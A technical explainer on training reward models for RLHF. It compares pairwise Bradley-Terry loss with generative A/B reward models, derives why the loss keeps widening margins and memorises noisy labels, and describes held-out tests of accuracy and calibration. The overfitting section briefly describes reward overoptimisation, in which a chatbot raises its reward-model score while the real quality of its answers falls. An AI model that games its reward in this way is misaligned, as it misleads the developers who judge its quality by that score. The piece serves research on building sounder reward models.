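# Why pairwise ranking losses can overfit reward models, and how generative preference training changes the picture

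## Two ways to train a reward model on the same comparisons

A reward model is a language model retrained to judge text. It reads an input, such as a user's question, and one or more candidate responses. Developers use its output in place of a human reader's judgment because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and no team of people could grade every response that a training run produces.

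Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A reward model is also useful without that last step. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n responses to one question and keeps the one with the highest score.

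### Preference pairs

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that different experts may give inconsistent absolute scores to similar responses. So an annotator usually sees an input with two responses and picks the better one. The input, the two responses and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair.

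Annotators often give more information than a pair retains. Lambert describes five-point scales running from "A much better" to "B much better", and an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work with no option for a tie. Developers usually keep only which response the annotator preferred and discard how strongly. They can also derive pairs from other kinds of feedback. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and the UltraFeedback dataset pairs the highest-rated response to an input with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

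The mark means only that one response was judged better than the other. Both may be right, or both wrong. Sometimes they hardly differ. Lambert reproduces a choice ChatGPT once offered him between two answers with nearly the same content, and a reward model would have learned very little from either selection.

The rest of this section uses one invented comparison. The input is "How long should I boil an egg?" The annotator preferred "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one" to "Boil it until it is done."

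### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from such pairs, one needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses with the chance that a person picks one of them. The usual rule is older than computing. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, who wrote of "playing strengths", and to the 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry that gave it its name. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If r is the logarithm of the strength, the rule becomes

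P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. In a reward model, the competitors are responses, and the score r(x, y) depends on both the input x and the response y.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Since both responses in a pair answer the same input, the added constant could even vary between inputs, so the comparisons can't show whether an answer about eggs is better than an answer about tax law. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, the calibration of its probabilities and its effects in use,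 and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that every response has a place on a single scale. For n responses to an input, it has only n − 1 free parameters to describe n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities. A single scale cannot represent cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. Human preferences are sometimes cyclic. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens because different attributes decide different comparisons. The paper also lists disagreement among annotators as a second violation of the model's assumptions.

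*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and what the standard training objective recovers when it doesn't. A Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences exactly if the data-generating process draws the preferred and rejected responses independently of each other for each input, as when one program writes the good answers and another the bad ones. If no such model fits, the training target is the closest one, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions) averaged over the pairs that people compare. This is somewhat reassuring, but it describes the target of training on the full distribution of comparisons, whereas overfitting comes from training on a finite sample.

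### One response in, one number out

The discriminative reward model builds the Bradley-Terry rule into its architecture. Developers take a trained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a small linear layer. The model reads the input followed by a single response, and at the last token it produces a vector (a long list of numbers) that summarises both. The new layer multiplies that vector by a list of learned weights and returns one number, r(x, y).

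For the egg question, the model runs twice. It reads the question with "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one" and returns, say, 1.3. It reads the question with "Boil it until it is done" and returns −0.4. Neither reading contains the other response. The two numbers meet only in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b)),

with y_a the preferred response and y_b the rejected one. This is the pairwise ranking loss, or Bradley-Terry loss. The difference inside it is the margin, here 1.7, and the loss comes to about 0.17. With a margin of zero it would be 0.69, and with a margin of −1.7, which would mean that the model had the pair the wrong way round, 1.87. Training changes the weights of the whole network, including those inherited from the language model, so as to bring the average loss down.

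Developers train the model to rank two responses but then use it to score each response alone, a mismatch that Xiao and Zhu point out. Scoring responses individually is convenient because reinforcement learning algorithms need a single number for each response.

### Two responses in, one word out

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token and states its judgement as text. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, give a plain version of the format. The model receives one continuous text made up of an instruction, the input and both responses. The instruction tells it to return "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. The model then does what any language model does and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The token A or B is the label token, and the loss is

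loss = −log P(A | text)

when the preferred response stands first. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, a later paper by the same group, write the loss for whichever label is correct, A or B. The general form matters in practice, because a model that saw the preferred response in first place every time could reach a low loss by answering A without reading anything.

Here is the egg pair in both formats, with invented outputs:

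| | Discriminative model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Text it reads | The question and "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one"; then, separately, the question and "Boil it until it is done" | An instruction to answer A or B, the question, the seven-minute response as A and the "until it is done" response as B, all in one text |
| What it returns | Two scores: 1.3 and −0.4 | Probabilities for the next token: 0.80 for A, 0.20 for B |
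| Loss | −log σ(1.7) ≈ 0.17 | −log 0.80 ≈ 0.22 |

The two losses have the same form. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and then converts these scores into probabilities. If one counts only the tokens A and B, the probability of A is σ(z_A − z_B), where z_A and z_B are their logits. The generative loss is therefore minus the log of the sigmoid of a difference, like the ranking loss, and Wang and colleagues use this identity to place the two kinds of training in one family.

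The discriminative model computes the difference by scoring each response separately and subtracting one score from the other. The generative model computes it in a single pass over both responses, so it can compare them at every layer of the network. It also uses an output layer already trained to predict words, whereas the discriminative model has to learn its scoring layer from the preference pairs.

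A generative model that reads two responses together can give inconsistent preferences. It may prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, as Wang and colleagues note in *RRC*. Its choice between two responses may also change when they swap places. A model that scores each response separately avoids both problems, because its scores rank all the responses on one scale and don't depend on the order in which it reads them.

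Papers use the term "generative reward model" differently. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses it for models that write an explanation before the verdict. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model that reads one response and answers whether it is good, with the probability of "Yes" as the score. Below, the term means a model that reads two responses together, unless the text says otherwise.

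### Scoring a new response with a model that only compares

A generative model of this kind has no score for a lone response, so its users have to give it something to compare with. In the procedure from *GRAM*, a language model first writes a reference response to the same input. The reward model then reads the new response in first place and the reference in second, and its user notes the probability of A. It reads them again in the opposite order, and this time the user notes the probability of B, which now stands for the new response. The score is the average:

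score = [P(A | new response first) + P(B | new response second)] / 2.

Suppose the new response is "Eight minutes, then cool it in cold water" and the reference is "Boil it for about ten minutes." If the model gives the new response 0.80 when it comes first, as A, and 0.60 when it comes second, as B, the score is the average, 0.70. Using both orders is meant to cancel any bias toward a position. A model that always gave 0.6 to the first response, regardless of content, would score every new response at 0.6 if the new response always came first. Averaged over both orders, the score would be 0.5, which correctly indicates that the model favors neither response.

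Descriptions of this method differ in small ways that matter for implementation. *GRAM* calls the score a log-probability, but its formula averages ordinary probabilities, so the score stays between 0 and 1. *Reward Auditor* defines the score as a log-probability. The version in *RRC* reads the two responses in one order only, and its reference is the response that the chatbot in training produces when it picks the most probable token at every step. To rank a whole list, Wang and colleagues draw one response from it at random as the reference and give it a score of 0.5.

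All of these scores depend on the reference. Against a very poor one, nearly every response would score close to 1, and the differences among good responses would shrink. The method also takes more compute, because it has to generate the reference and process a longer text twice, while a discriminative model needs only one pass.

### Four failures that share a name

Writers on reward models use "overfitting" for at least four different problems, and the case against the pairwise loss depends on which one they mean.

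A reward model overfits, in the strict sense, when further training makes it fit its training pairs better but do worse on unseen pairs from the same source, meaning the same kinds of questions, response-writing models and annotators. Overfitting is common enough that, according to Lambert, most practitioners train a reward model on each pair only once.

Memorisation concerns how a model gets a particular pair right. If it has learned that the words "soft yolk" in this one conversation go with the preferred response, it will rank the egg pair correctly without having learned anything about answering questions. Lambert defines overfitting through memorisation, and the two often occur together, but one can occur without the other. A model may memorise a few hundred odd or mislabelled pairs while its accuracy on unseen pairs holds steady.

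A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training source but fails elsewhere. The preferred egg answer is the longer one. If annotators in that source mostly chose longer answers, a model could do well by measuring length, even on unseen pairs from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test would not expose the shortcut. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry reward models tend to rely on such surface correlations because they cannot reason about a response before scoring it. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, warns that a model trained only on win-lose pairs is "prone to overfitting to shortcut features", which treats overfitting and shortcut learning as one failure.

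Overoptimisation happens later, to the chatbot trained against the reward model. The chatbot's scores keep rising after the true quality of its responses has begun to fall. For example, it might pad its cooking advice with confident detail that users don't want. Lambert recounts an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, built one reward model from each half and trained a chatbot against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Overfitting gives the chatbot more reward model errors to exploit, but preventing it would not eliminate overoptimisation, because annotators' choices are only a proxy for what users want.

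### Whether the format matters

A change of format could affect what a reward model learns even when the pairs, the starting language model and the mathematical form of the loss stay the same. There is precedent for such an effect. Razin and colleagues compared discriminative reward models with "implicit" ones, which take their score from the probability that a language model assigns to the response. Both kinds used the same data, loss and starting model. The implicit models were less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, because they relied more on particular tokens, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A small difference in how a model computes its score can thus change what it learns, and which model looks better can depend on the test.

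Wang and colleagues claim that the generative format generalises better than training with the pairwise loss, which they suspect makes it too easy for a capable language model to fit its training pairs. Lambert, by contrast, writes in a textbook that generative reward models tend to trail existing ones on reward-model evaluations, but that category is broad and includes ordinary chatbots prompted to act as judges.

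The claim of overfitting also needs more support than a claim of better generalisation. If a discriminative model loses to a generative one on questions from a new source, it may have overfitted, or it may have learned a shortcut that still works well on the training source. Distinguishing the two requires measuring accuracy on unseen pairs from the training source throughout training. We therefore need to find out whether anything in the pairwise loss pushes a discriminative model towards fitting its pairs too closely, and whether the experiments that favour the generative format show this happening.

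## How the pairwise loss pushes a model to memorise its training pairs

The pairwise loss depends on a training pair only through its margin, so the effect of training on the pair depends on how the loss changes with the margin.

### The push on one pair

Reward models learn by gradient descent. At each step an algorithm works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With m for the margin, the loss and its slope are

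loss = −log σ(m), slope = −(1 − σ(m)).

Here σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the annotator's recorded choice, and 1 − σ(m) is the probability it gives to the opposite choice. The slope is always negative, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. Because the margin is the difference between the two scores, each step pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with the same strength, 1 − σ(m).

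| Margin | Loss | Push, 1 − σ(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The egg pair has a margin of 1.7, so it gets a push of 0.15. If the annotator had preferred "Boil it until it is done", the same two scores would have given a margin of −1.7 and a push of 0.85. The push is therefore largest on the pairs the model ranks wrongly, which is sensible.

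The problem arises when the margin is already large. The push to widen it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit of margin, but it never reaches zero. At a margin of 6, the model already gives the recorded choice a probability of 99.75%, yet another training step on that pair would still widen the gap. The hinge loss, by contrast, is exactly zero once the margin passes a set threshold, and from then on the pair has no influence on training.

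### A loss with no lowest point

If a model already ranks every training pair as the annotators did, doubling all the weights in its scoring layer keeps the ranking the same but doubles every margin, which lowers the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no model with finite scores reaches zero, so there is no best model for training to converge to.

If the model misranks even one training pair, scaling up its scores raises the loss on that pair. Doubling the scores, for example, takes a margin of −1 to −2 and the loss from 1.31 to 2.13. At some scale, this increase outweighs the reductions on all the other pairs, so errors on the training set keep the scores finite. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that, for linear classifiers, the loss has no finite minimiser if some setting of the weights classifies all the training data correctly. *A Model of Double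 Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) notes that where no such setting exists and the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped in every direction), gradient descent converges to a single bounded solution.

These results apply directly to a reward model in which only the scoring layer learns. The model summarises input x and response y as a vector h(x, y), and the scoring layer has weights u. The margin of a pair is u · [h(x, preferred) − h(x, rejected)], where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Each pair supplies one difference vector, and training adjusts u to make its product with every difference vector positive.

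Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when such a u exists, gradient descent drives the loss to zero and the margin of every training pair grows without limit. The weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising a pair's margin from 4 to 6 takes roughly seven times as many steps in total. Meanwhile, the direction of u, meaning the proportions among its entries, approaches the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible for a given overall size of u.

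The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this limit to explain why such classifiers often do well on unseen data, since standard bounds guarantee a low error rate for a linear classifier that separates its training data by a wide margin. Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, for far longer than it needed to fit them. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the network became far more confident in its remaining mistakes, and the held-out loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18.

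A model can therefore rank well even if its loss has no finite minimum. But a reward model's confidence also matters, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists the drift of preference probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models.

All of this applies only if the reward model can rank every training pair as labelled. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires them to have at least as many entries as there are training pairs, a suitable u exists for any labels, even random ones. Preference datasets usually contain tens of thousands of pairs and the vectors only a few thousand entries, so a scoring layer alone often can't fit every label. But developers usually train the whole network, and a network with billions of weights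 has much more capacity to fit them.

### A pair on which people disagree

Fitting every label would be harmless if every label were right. Take instead a pair on which 73% of people prefer response A and 27% prefer response B. If a model gives A a lead of m, its expected loss on a new annotator's choice is

0.73 × [−log σ(m)] + 0.27 × [−log σ(−m)].

The lowest value is at the margin for which σ(m) equals 0.73, which is about 1.0. Suppose the dataset holds one label for this pair, and that the annotator picked A:

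| Margin | Loss on the recorded label | Expected loss on a new annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 1.62 |

The losses in both columns fall until the margin reaches 1. After that, the training loss keeps falling while the expected loss rises, and past a margin of about 2.2 the model does worse on this pair than a model that scores A and B equally. At a margin of 6, the training loss is almost zero and the expected loss is nearly three times the best achievable.

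If a hundred people had judged the pair, with 73 choosing A and 27 choosing B, the margin m would settle at 1.0. The votes for A would push it up with a total strength of 73 × (1 − σ(m)), the votes for B would push it down with a total strength of 27 × σ(m), and the two would cancel at that value. With only one label, there is no opposing term, so the loss keeps pushing the margin in the same direction.

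In this example the recorded label matches the majority preference, so the model ranks the pair correctly but is overconfident. In 27% of cases the single annotator will have picked B, and the same training then gives B a lead of 6, with an expected loss of 4.38. A model that memorised one label for each of many such pairs would agree with a new annotator about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), compared with 73% for a model that had learned which response most people prefer. Memorising single labels therefore reduces accuracy as well as calibration, at least on the stored pairs.

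### One comparison beside a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) turns this into a formal result about reward models. It reduces the problem to a choice among three options, with no text. Option 1 has a true score of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true scores of 0. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so option 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2, but only one of options 1 and 3.

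Option 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons, so the score gap that minimises the loss is close to the true gap of 1. Option 3 appears in only one comparison, against option 1, so its score can move without affecting the fit to any other data. The loss keeps falling as option 3's score goes to minus infinity if it lost that comparison, or to plus infinity if it won, which has a probability of 27%. The estimated gap is infinite either way, although the true gap is 1. If option 3 won, it also gets the highest estimated score of the three, and a system trained to maximise that score will choose it every time and earn a true score of 0 instead of 1.

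Zhu and colleagues build a theorem on this example. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with a probability of at least 0.09, fully minimising the loss produces scores whose expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison involves option 3 with probability 1/n. The chance that exactly one of the n comparisons involves option 3 is then at least 0.36, and the chance that option 3 wins it is more than 0.26, so the chance of both is a little over 0.09. For the claim about loss, the probability is in fact at least 0.36, because a correct label also produces an infinite gap, and the expected loss is still infinite when 27% of new annotators would choose the other way. The 0.09 applies to the companion result, that the system ends up choosing the wrong option.

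The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. It shows that a bad problem exists for every n, but not that most problems are bad. If the chance of each comparison stays fixed while the dataset grows, the estimated scores converge to the true ones, as Zhu and colleagues also point out. Their construction avoids this by making option 3 rarer as n increases. The theorem also assumes that the model is a table with one unbounded number per option, so nothing learned about option 2 carries over to option 3, and that training runs until the loss is fully minimised. After a single step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In a typical sample where option 3 won its only comparison, those differences are about +461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and +1 for option 3. Option 1 is well ahead, and only prolonged training would change the order.

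To see whether real networks behave similarly, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They replaced the human labels with random draws from a Bradley-Terry model, using scores from a larger reward model. Under the ordinary pairwise loss, test loss began to rise after one to two passes over the data. Cyclic preferences or careless annotators can't explain the rise, because the labels came from the Bradley-Terry model. The experiment shows that reward models can overfit noisy single labels under the pairwise loss, but it doesn't show that rarely compared responses are the cause. On a second dataset, of summaries, test accuracy held up much better. Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to replace the hard labels with soft ones as training proceeds.

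### Why preference data resembles the option compared once

Developers usually spend their annotation budget on new inputs and responses rather than on repeated judgments of the same pair, so most texts appear in very few comparisons. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses two datasets that are typical in this way. In PRISM, users saw between three and four responses on average at the first turn of a conversation and two at each later turn. In the Community dataset, they saw four at every turn, so each response can be compared with at most three others, all judged by the same user.

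One user's ranking of a handful of responses doesn't contradict itself, so a table with a separate score for each text could fit every label, with infinite gaps between the scores. This would be the three-option example without the thousand comparisons. The table would have no score for a response outside the dataset.

Unlike such a table, a language model computes its scores for "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one" and "Eight minutes, then cool it in cold water" with the same weights, and the two sentences have much in common. If training on one also moves the other's score in the right direction, then thousands of single comparisons can substitute for repeated ones. The resemblance to option 3 therefore depends on how much of each update carries over to other texts.

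### What one update does to other responses

Razin and colleagues derived a formula for this. Assume that only the scoring layer learns, so that the vectors h stay fixed. The slope of the loss with respect to the scoring weights u is −(1 − σ(m)) × [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]. A training step on one pair therefore adds to u the difference vector of that pair, multiplied by the push and by the learning rate η, a small number that sets the step size. The score of any other response y′ to an input x′ then changes by

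η × (1 − σ(m)) × h(x′, y′) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)].

The final product measures how well the new response's vector aligns with the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' vectors. The new response's score rises if its vector is more like the preferred response's, falls if it is more like the rejected response's, and stays the same if it is orthogonal to the difference. The words of the responses affect this change only through their vectors. Replacing h(x′, y′) with the difference vector of an unseen pair gives the change in that pair's margin.

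An update can lower the training loss by the same amount whether it generalises or only stores a single pair, as an invented example shows. Suppose the egg pair's difference vector has two nonzero entries, each with the value 1. The shared entry reflects that the preferred answer is more specific, a quality that distinguishes good from bad answers to many questions. The private entry reflects something found only in this pair, perhaps the phrase "soft yolk". At a margin of zero, one step widens the egg pair's own margin by η × 0.5 × (1 + 1) = η. It widens the margin of an unseen pair, in which the better answer is again the more specific one, by η × 0.5 × 1, or half as much. If the shared entry were instead 0 and the private entry 1.41, the egg pair's margin would still widen by η and the training loss would fall by the same amount, but the unseen pair's margin wouldn't change.

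The next example has 100 training pairs, each with a specific answer, a vague answer and a private entry. The annotators chose the specific answer in 73 pairs and the vague one in 27. The difference vector always runs from the rejected answer to the preferred one, so the shared entry is −1 in those 27 pairs. Training then goes through three stages.

1. At the start every pair has a push of 0.5. The pushes on the weight for specificity add up across pairs, to 0.5 × (73 − 27) = 23, while each private weight receives only 0.5. The model learns the general rule first.
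2. When the weight for specificity reaches about 1.0, the 73 pairs and the 27 pairs push it in opposite directions with equal force, as in the example with a hundred votes. If the vectors had no private entries, training would end here, with a well-calibrated model. But no other pair opposes the push on a private weight, so the private weights keep growing, and those of the 27 dissenting pairs grow nearly three times as fast as the others, with a push of 0.73 against 0.27.
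3. Eventually the private weights of the dissenting pairs outweigh the rule, and the model ranks all 100 pairs as labelled. With the exceptions stored, they hardly push back any more, and the weight for specificity starts to climb again. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues it climbs forever, at about 0.46 times the logarithm of the number of steps.

During training, accuracy on the training pairs rises from 73% to 100%. On new pairs of the same kind, the margin is just the weight for specificity, since training never changed their private entries. The model picks the specific answer every time and agrees with 73% of annotators throughout. Its expected loss on the new pairs falls to 0.58 and then rises without limit, so the model has overfitted by loss but not by accuracy.

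Real vectors divide less neatly, so the private entry of a mislabelled pair may overlap a little with features of unseen responses. The stored mistake then shifts the scores of those responses too, which can lower accuracy as well. The amount of overlap has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula.

Razin and colleagues used the max-margin result to prove something more hopeful. If the vectors are fixed and the scoring layer can fit the training set perfectly, a discriminative model trained for enough steps correctly ranks every unseen pair that the max-margin direction ranks correctly. The theorem also assumes that each training response is a single token, though their experiments drop this condition. Long training is then safe for accuracy if the language model's vectors separate good answers from bad ones along directions that hold across inputs, but harmful if the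 max-margin direction depends heavily on the features of particular pairs.

Trained reward models show some sign of storing exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues compared how a model treats a pair when the pair is in its training set and when it isn't. In the PRISM dataset, where the models had learned to favour longer responses, the pairs with the largest difference tended to have a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. That fits the 27 dissenting pairs well. They also found that the strongest sign of memorisation was a large gap between the users' ratings of the two responses, which fits less well because such easy pairs should need little storing. The measure may partly explain this, since it compares probabilities. A pair counts as partly memorised if training on it widens its margin, even when the model would have ranked it correctly anyway, and the pairwise loss widens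 margins on easy pairs too. For PRISM, the researchers had also built the rating gap into the loss. They acknowledge that all these findings are associations.

### What training the whole network adds

The results proved so far about updates and limits apply to a scoring layer on top of fixed vectors. This setup matches some competitive reward models, which leave the underlying network unchanged. Most developers, however, train all the weights, which changes the vectors too.

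When the whole network is trained, the push on a pair's margin is still 1 − σ(m), because that follows from the loss alone. The formula for other responses gains extra terms for the movement of the vectors. According to Razin and colleagues, these terms depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret. The evidence that they don't undo the main effect comes from experiments that trained the whole network.

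*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examines the size of the updates instead. In the scoring layer, the size of a pair's update is exactly the push, 1 − σ(m), multiplied by the distance between the two response vectors. For the rest of the network, the paper derives only an upper bound of the same form, which rests on an assumption about how smoothly the vectors respond to changes in the weights. Measurements fit this pattern. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, those with more distant vectors produced larger updates. Two pieces of code that differ by one fatal bug have similar vectors, so the pair gets a weak update even when the model ranks it wrongly. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request have distant vectors, so that pair gets a strong update. How much the model learns from a pair therefore depends on the distance as well as the push, and the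 distance is unrelated to whether the ranking is right.

Training the whole network also makes it easier to memorise pairs. With fixed vectors, the scoring layer can only use differences that are already there. If two responses have almost the same vector, the layer needs very large weights to separate them, and if a mislabelled pair has no distinctive features, the layer may be unable to fit it at all. When every layer is trained, the network can create the missing difference by changing how it represents the two texts. It can also learn better shared features, for example by making the vectors more sensitive to whether an answer is correct. Pretraining probably favours shared features at first, because a language model already represents meaning in ways that apply across many texts, and updates to those features add up over many pairs. It is therefore plausible that large reward models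 first learn the rule and then memorise the exceptions, as in the invented case, but no one has proved this for a full network.

Reward model training also differs from what the theorems assume in two ways. The theorems describe the limit of endless training, but developers often stop after one pass, when each pair has contributed to a single update. The max-margin result also applies to plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues show an example in which Adam, the kind of optimiser most developers use for language models, fits all the training data but converges to a different direction. The absence of a finite minimum doesn't depend on the optimiser, but the direction in which the scores grow does, and that direction determines which unseen pairs the model ranks correctly.

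The generative loss has the same form as the pairwise loss, with the gap between the logits of A and B in place of the margin, so its push to widen that gap never reaches zero either. Soudry and colleagues extended their theorem to this kind of loss with any number of classes, so a generative model with fixed vectors and hard labels also has no finite minimum when it can fit all its training pairs. If the generative format does overfit less, the cause must be what the model computes before the loss, such as how it represents two responses that it reads together, and how hard that makes it to fit each pair by features unique to that pair, rather than the shape of the loss curve.

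## Testing whether a reward model has memorised or learned

The training loss can't show whether a reward model has memorised its pairs or learned a rule, so developers have to test the finished model on pairs it didn't train on. They can easily measure loss, accuracy and calibration on pairs held out from the training source. Testing on reworded responses, responses from other models and new subject areas takes more work, but it can expose faults that don't appear on the held-out pairs.

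### Training loss and held-out loss

The held-out set consists of the pairs that a developer sets aside before training. All pairs with the same input should go to the same side of the split, because otherwise memorisation can be mistaken for learning. Suppose annotators ranked three answers to the egg question, and the training set contains "first beats second" and "second beats third". If "first beats third" is in the held-out set, a model that merely stored a score for each answer would get that pair right too.

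The training log can also be misleading. Software usually records the loss on each batch just before the update. During the first pass, the model hasn't yet trained on those pairs, so the recorded loss will be close to the held-out loss however much the model later memorises. To see the gap, the developer has to run the finished model over the training pairs again. A much lower loss on those pairs than on held-out pairs is a sign of memorisation, but it doesn't show that the memorisation is harmful.

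A more direct test is to flip the labels of a few hundred randomly chosen training pairs before training. If the model ranks 75% of held-out pairs as labelled, a general rule alone would agree with about 25% of the flipped labels. A model that agrees with 60% of them has memorised many of them.

A rising held-out loss is the usual warning sign of overfitting, but it can occur without any fall in accuracy, as it did with Soudry and colleagues' image classifier. In this invented example, a developer tests three saved versions of one model on the same 100 held-out pairs. For simplicity, all the margins in a version are the same size, and they are positive where the model is right and negative where it is wrong.

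| Version | Accuracy | Size of margins | Confidence | Loss | Loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 75% | 1 | 73% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Middle | 76% | 2 | 88% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Late | 76% | 4 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.55 |

In the late version, each of the 76 correctly ranked pairs has a loss of 0.018 and each of the 24 misranked pairs has a loss of 4.02, so nearly all of the average loss comes from the misranked pairs. The late version makes no more mistakes than the middle version, but it is far more confident in each one.

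For the last column, the developer divides every score by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss. In practice it is best to choose this constant on a separate set of held-out pairs. For the late version, the constant is about 3.5. Dividing changes no ranking, so if it removes the rise in loss, the scale of the scores was the only problem. If the loss still rises after rescaling, either the model misranks more pairs than before or its largest margins are no longer on the pairs it ranks correctly.

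### Held-out accuracy

Accuracy on held-out pairs shows whether the ranking has got worse, which the loss alone does not. The differences are often small. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports 81.4% after one pass over the UltraFeedback training pairs and 80.9% after two, at the same learning rate. With 2,000 held-out pairs, each such figure would have a standard error of about 0.9 points from chance alone.

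It helps to test both versions on the same pairs and count only those on which they disagree. Suppose that, out of 2,000 pairs, only the first version is right on 60 and only the second is right on 50. The difference of 10 pairs is half a percentage point, but its standard error is about 10.5 pairs, so the result is no evidence of a decline. Detecting a half-point loss would take many more pairs.

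Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate a reward model can be on held-out pairs. If annotators split 73 to 27 on each pair, as in the earlier examples, a model with 95% accuracy on its training pairs and 73% on held-out pairs has memorised many labels, but it still ranks responses as well as the data allow.

High held-out accuracy rules out the worst kind of overfitting, but not shortcuts such as a preference for longer answers.

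### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly ranks 80% of the pairs on which it is 80% confident. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured this with expected calibration error. They sorted pairs into ten equally wide confidence bands, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each band. A model's confidence in its own choice between two responses can't be below 50%, so the lower five bands are always empty. The late version in the table above has an error of 22 points.

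LeVine and colleagues tested one small open reward model on summaries like those it had trained on. It ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly, with a calibration error of 14.5%. Calibration error doesn't show whether a model's confidence was too high or too low, so a developer should check that as well. Even clear overconfidence doesn't prove memorisation, because a mismatch between the training and test labels can also cause it.

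Questions with several equally good answers can also reveal misplaced confidence. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public test for reward models, includes 102 of them, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It checks whether a model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" shows a strong preference between two equally good answers.

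### Reworded responses

If a reward model has learned what makes the egg answer good, it should also prefer "Give it seven minutes if you like the yolk soft, or ten if you want it firm." This is a harder test than ordinary held-out pairs because it changes the words but keeps the meaning.

Razin and colleagues tested this in a very simple setting. Each input was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they marked as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. They trained two reward models from each of four small language models: a discriminative one, which uses a scoring layer, and an implicit one, which scores a response by how much training has raised its probability. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even for statements that were not in the training data.

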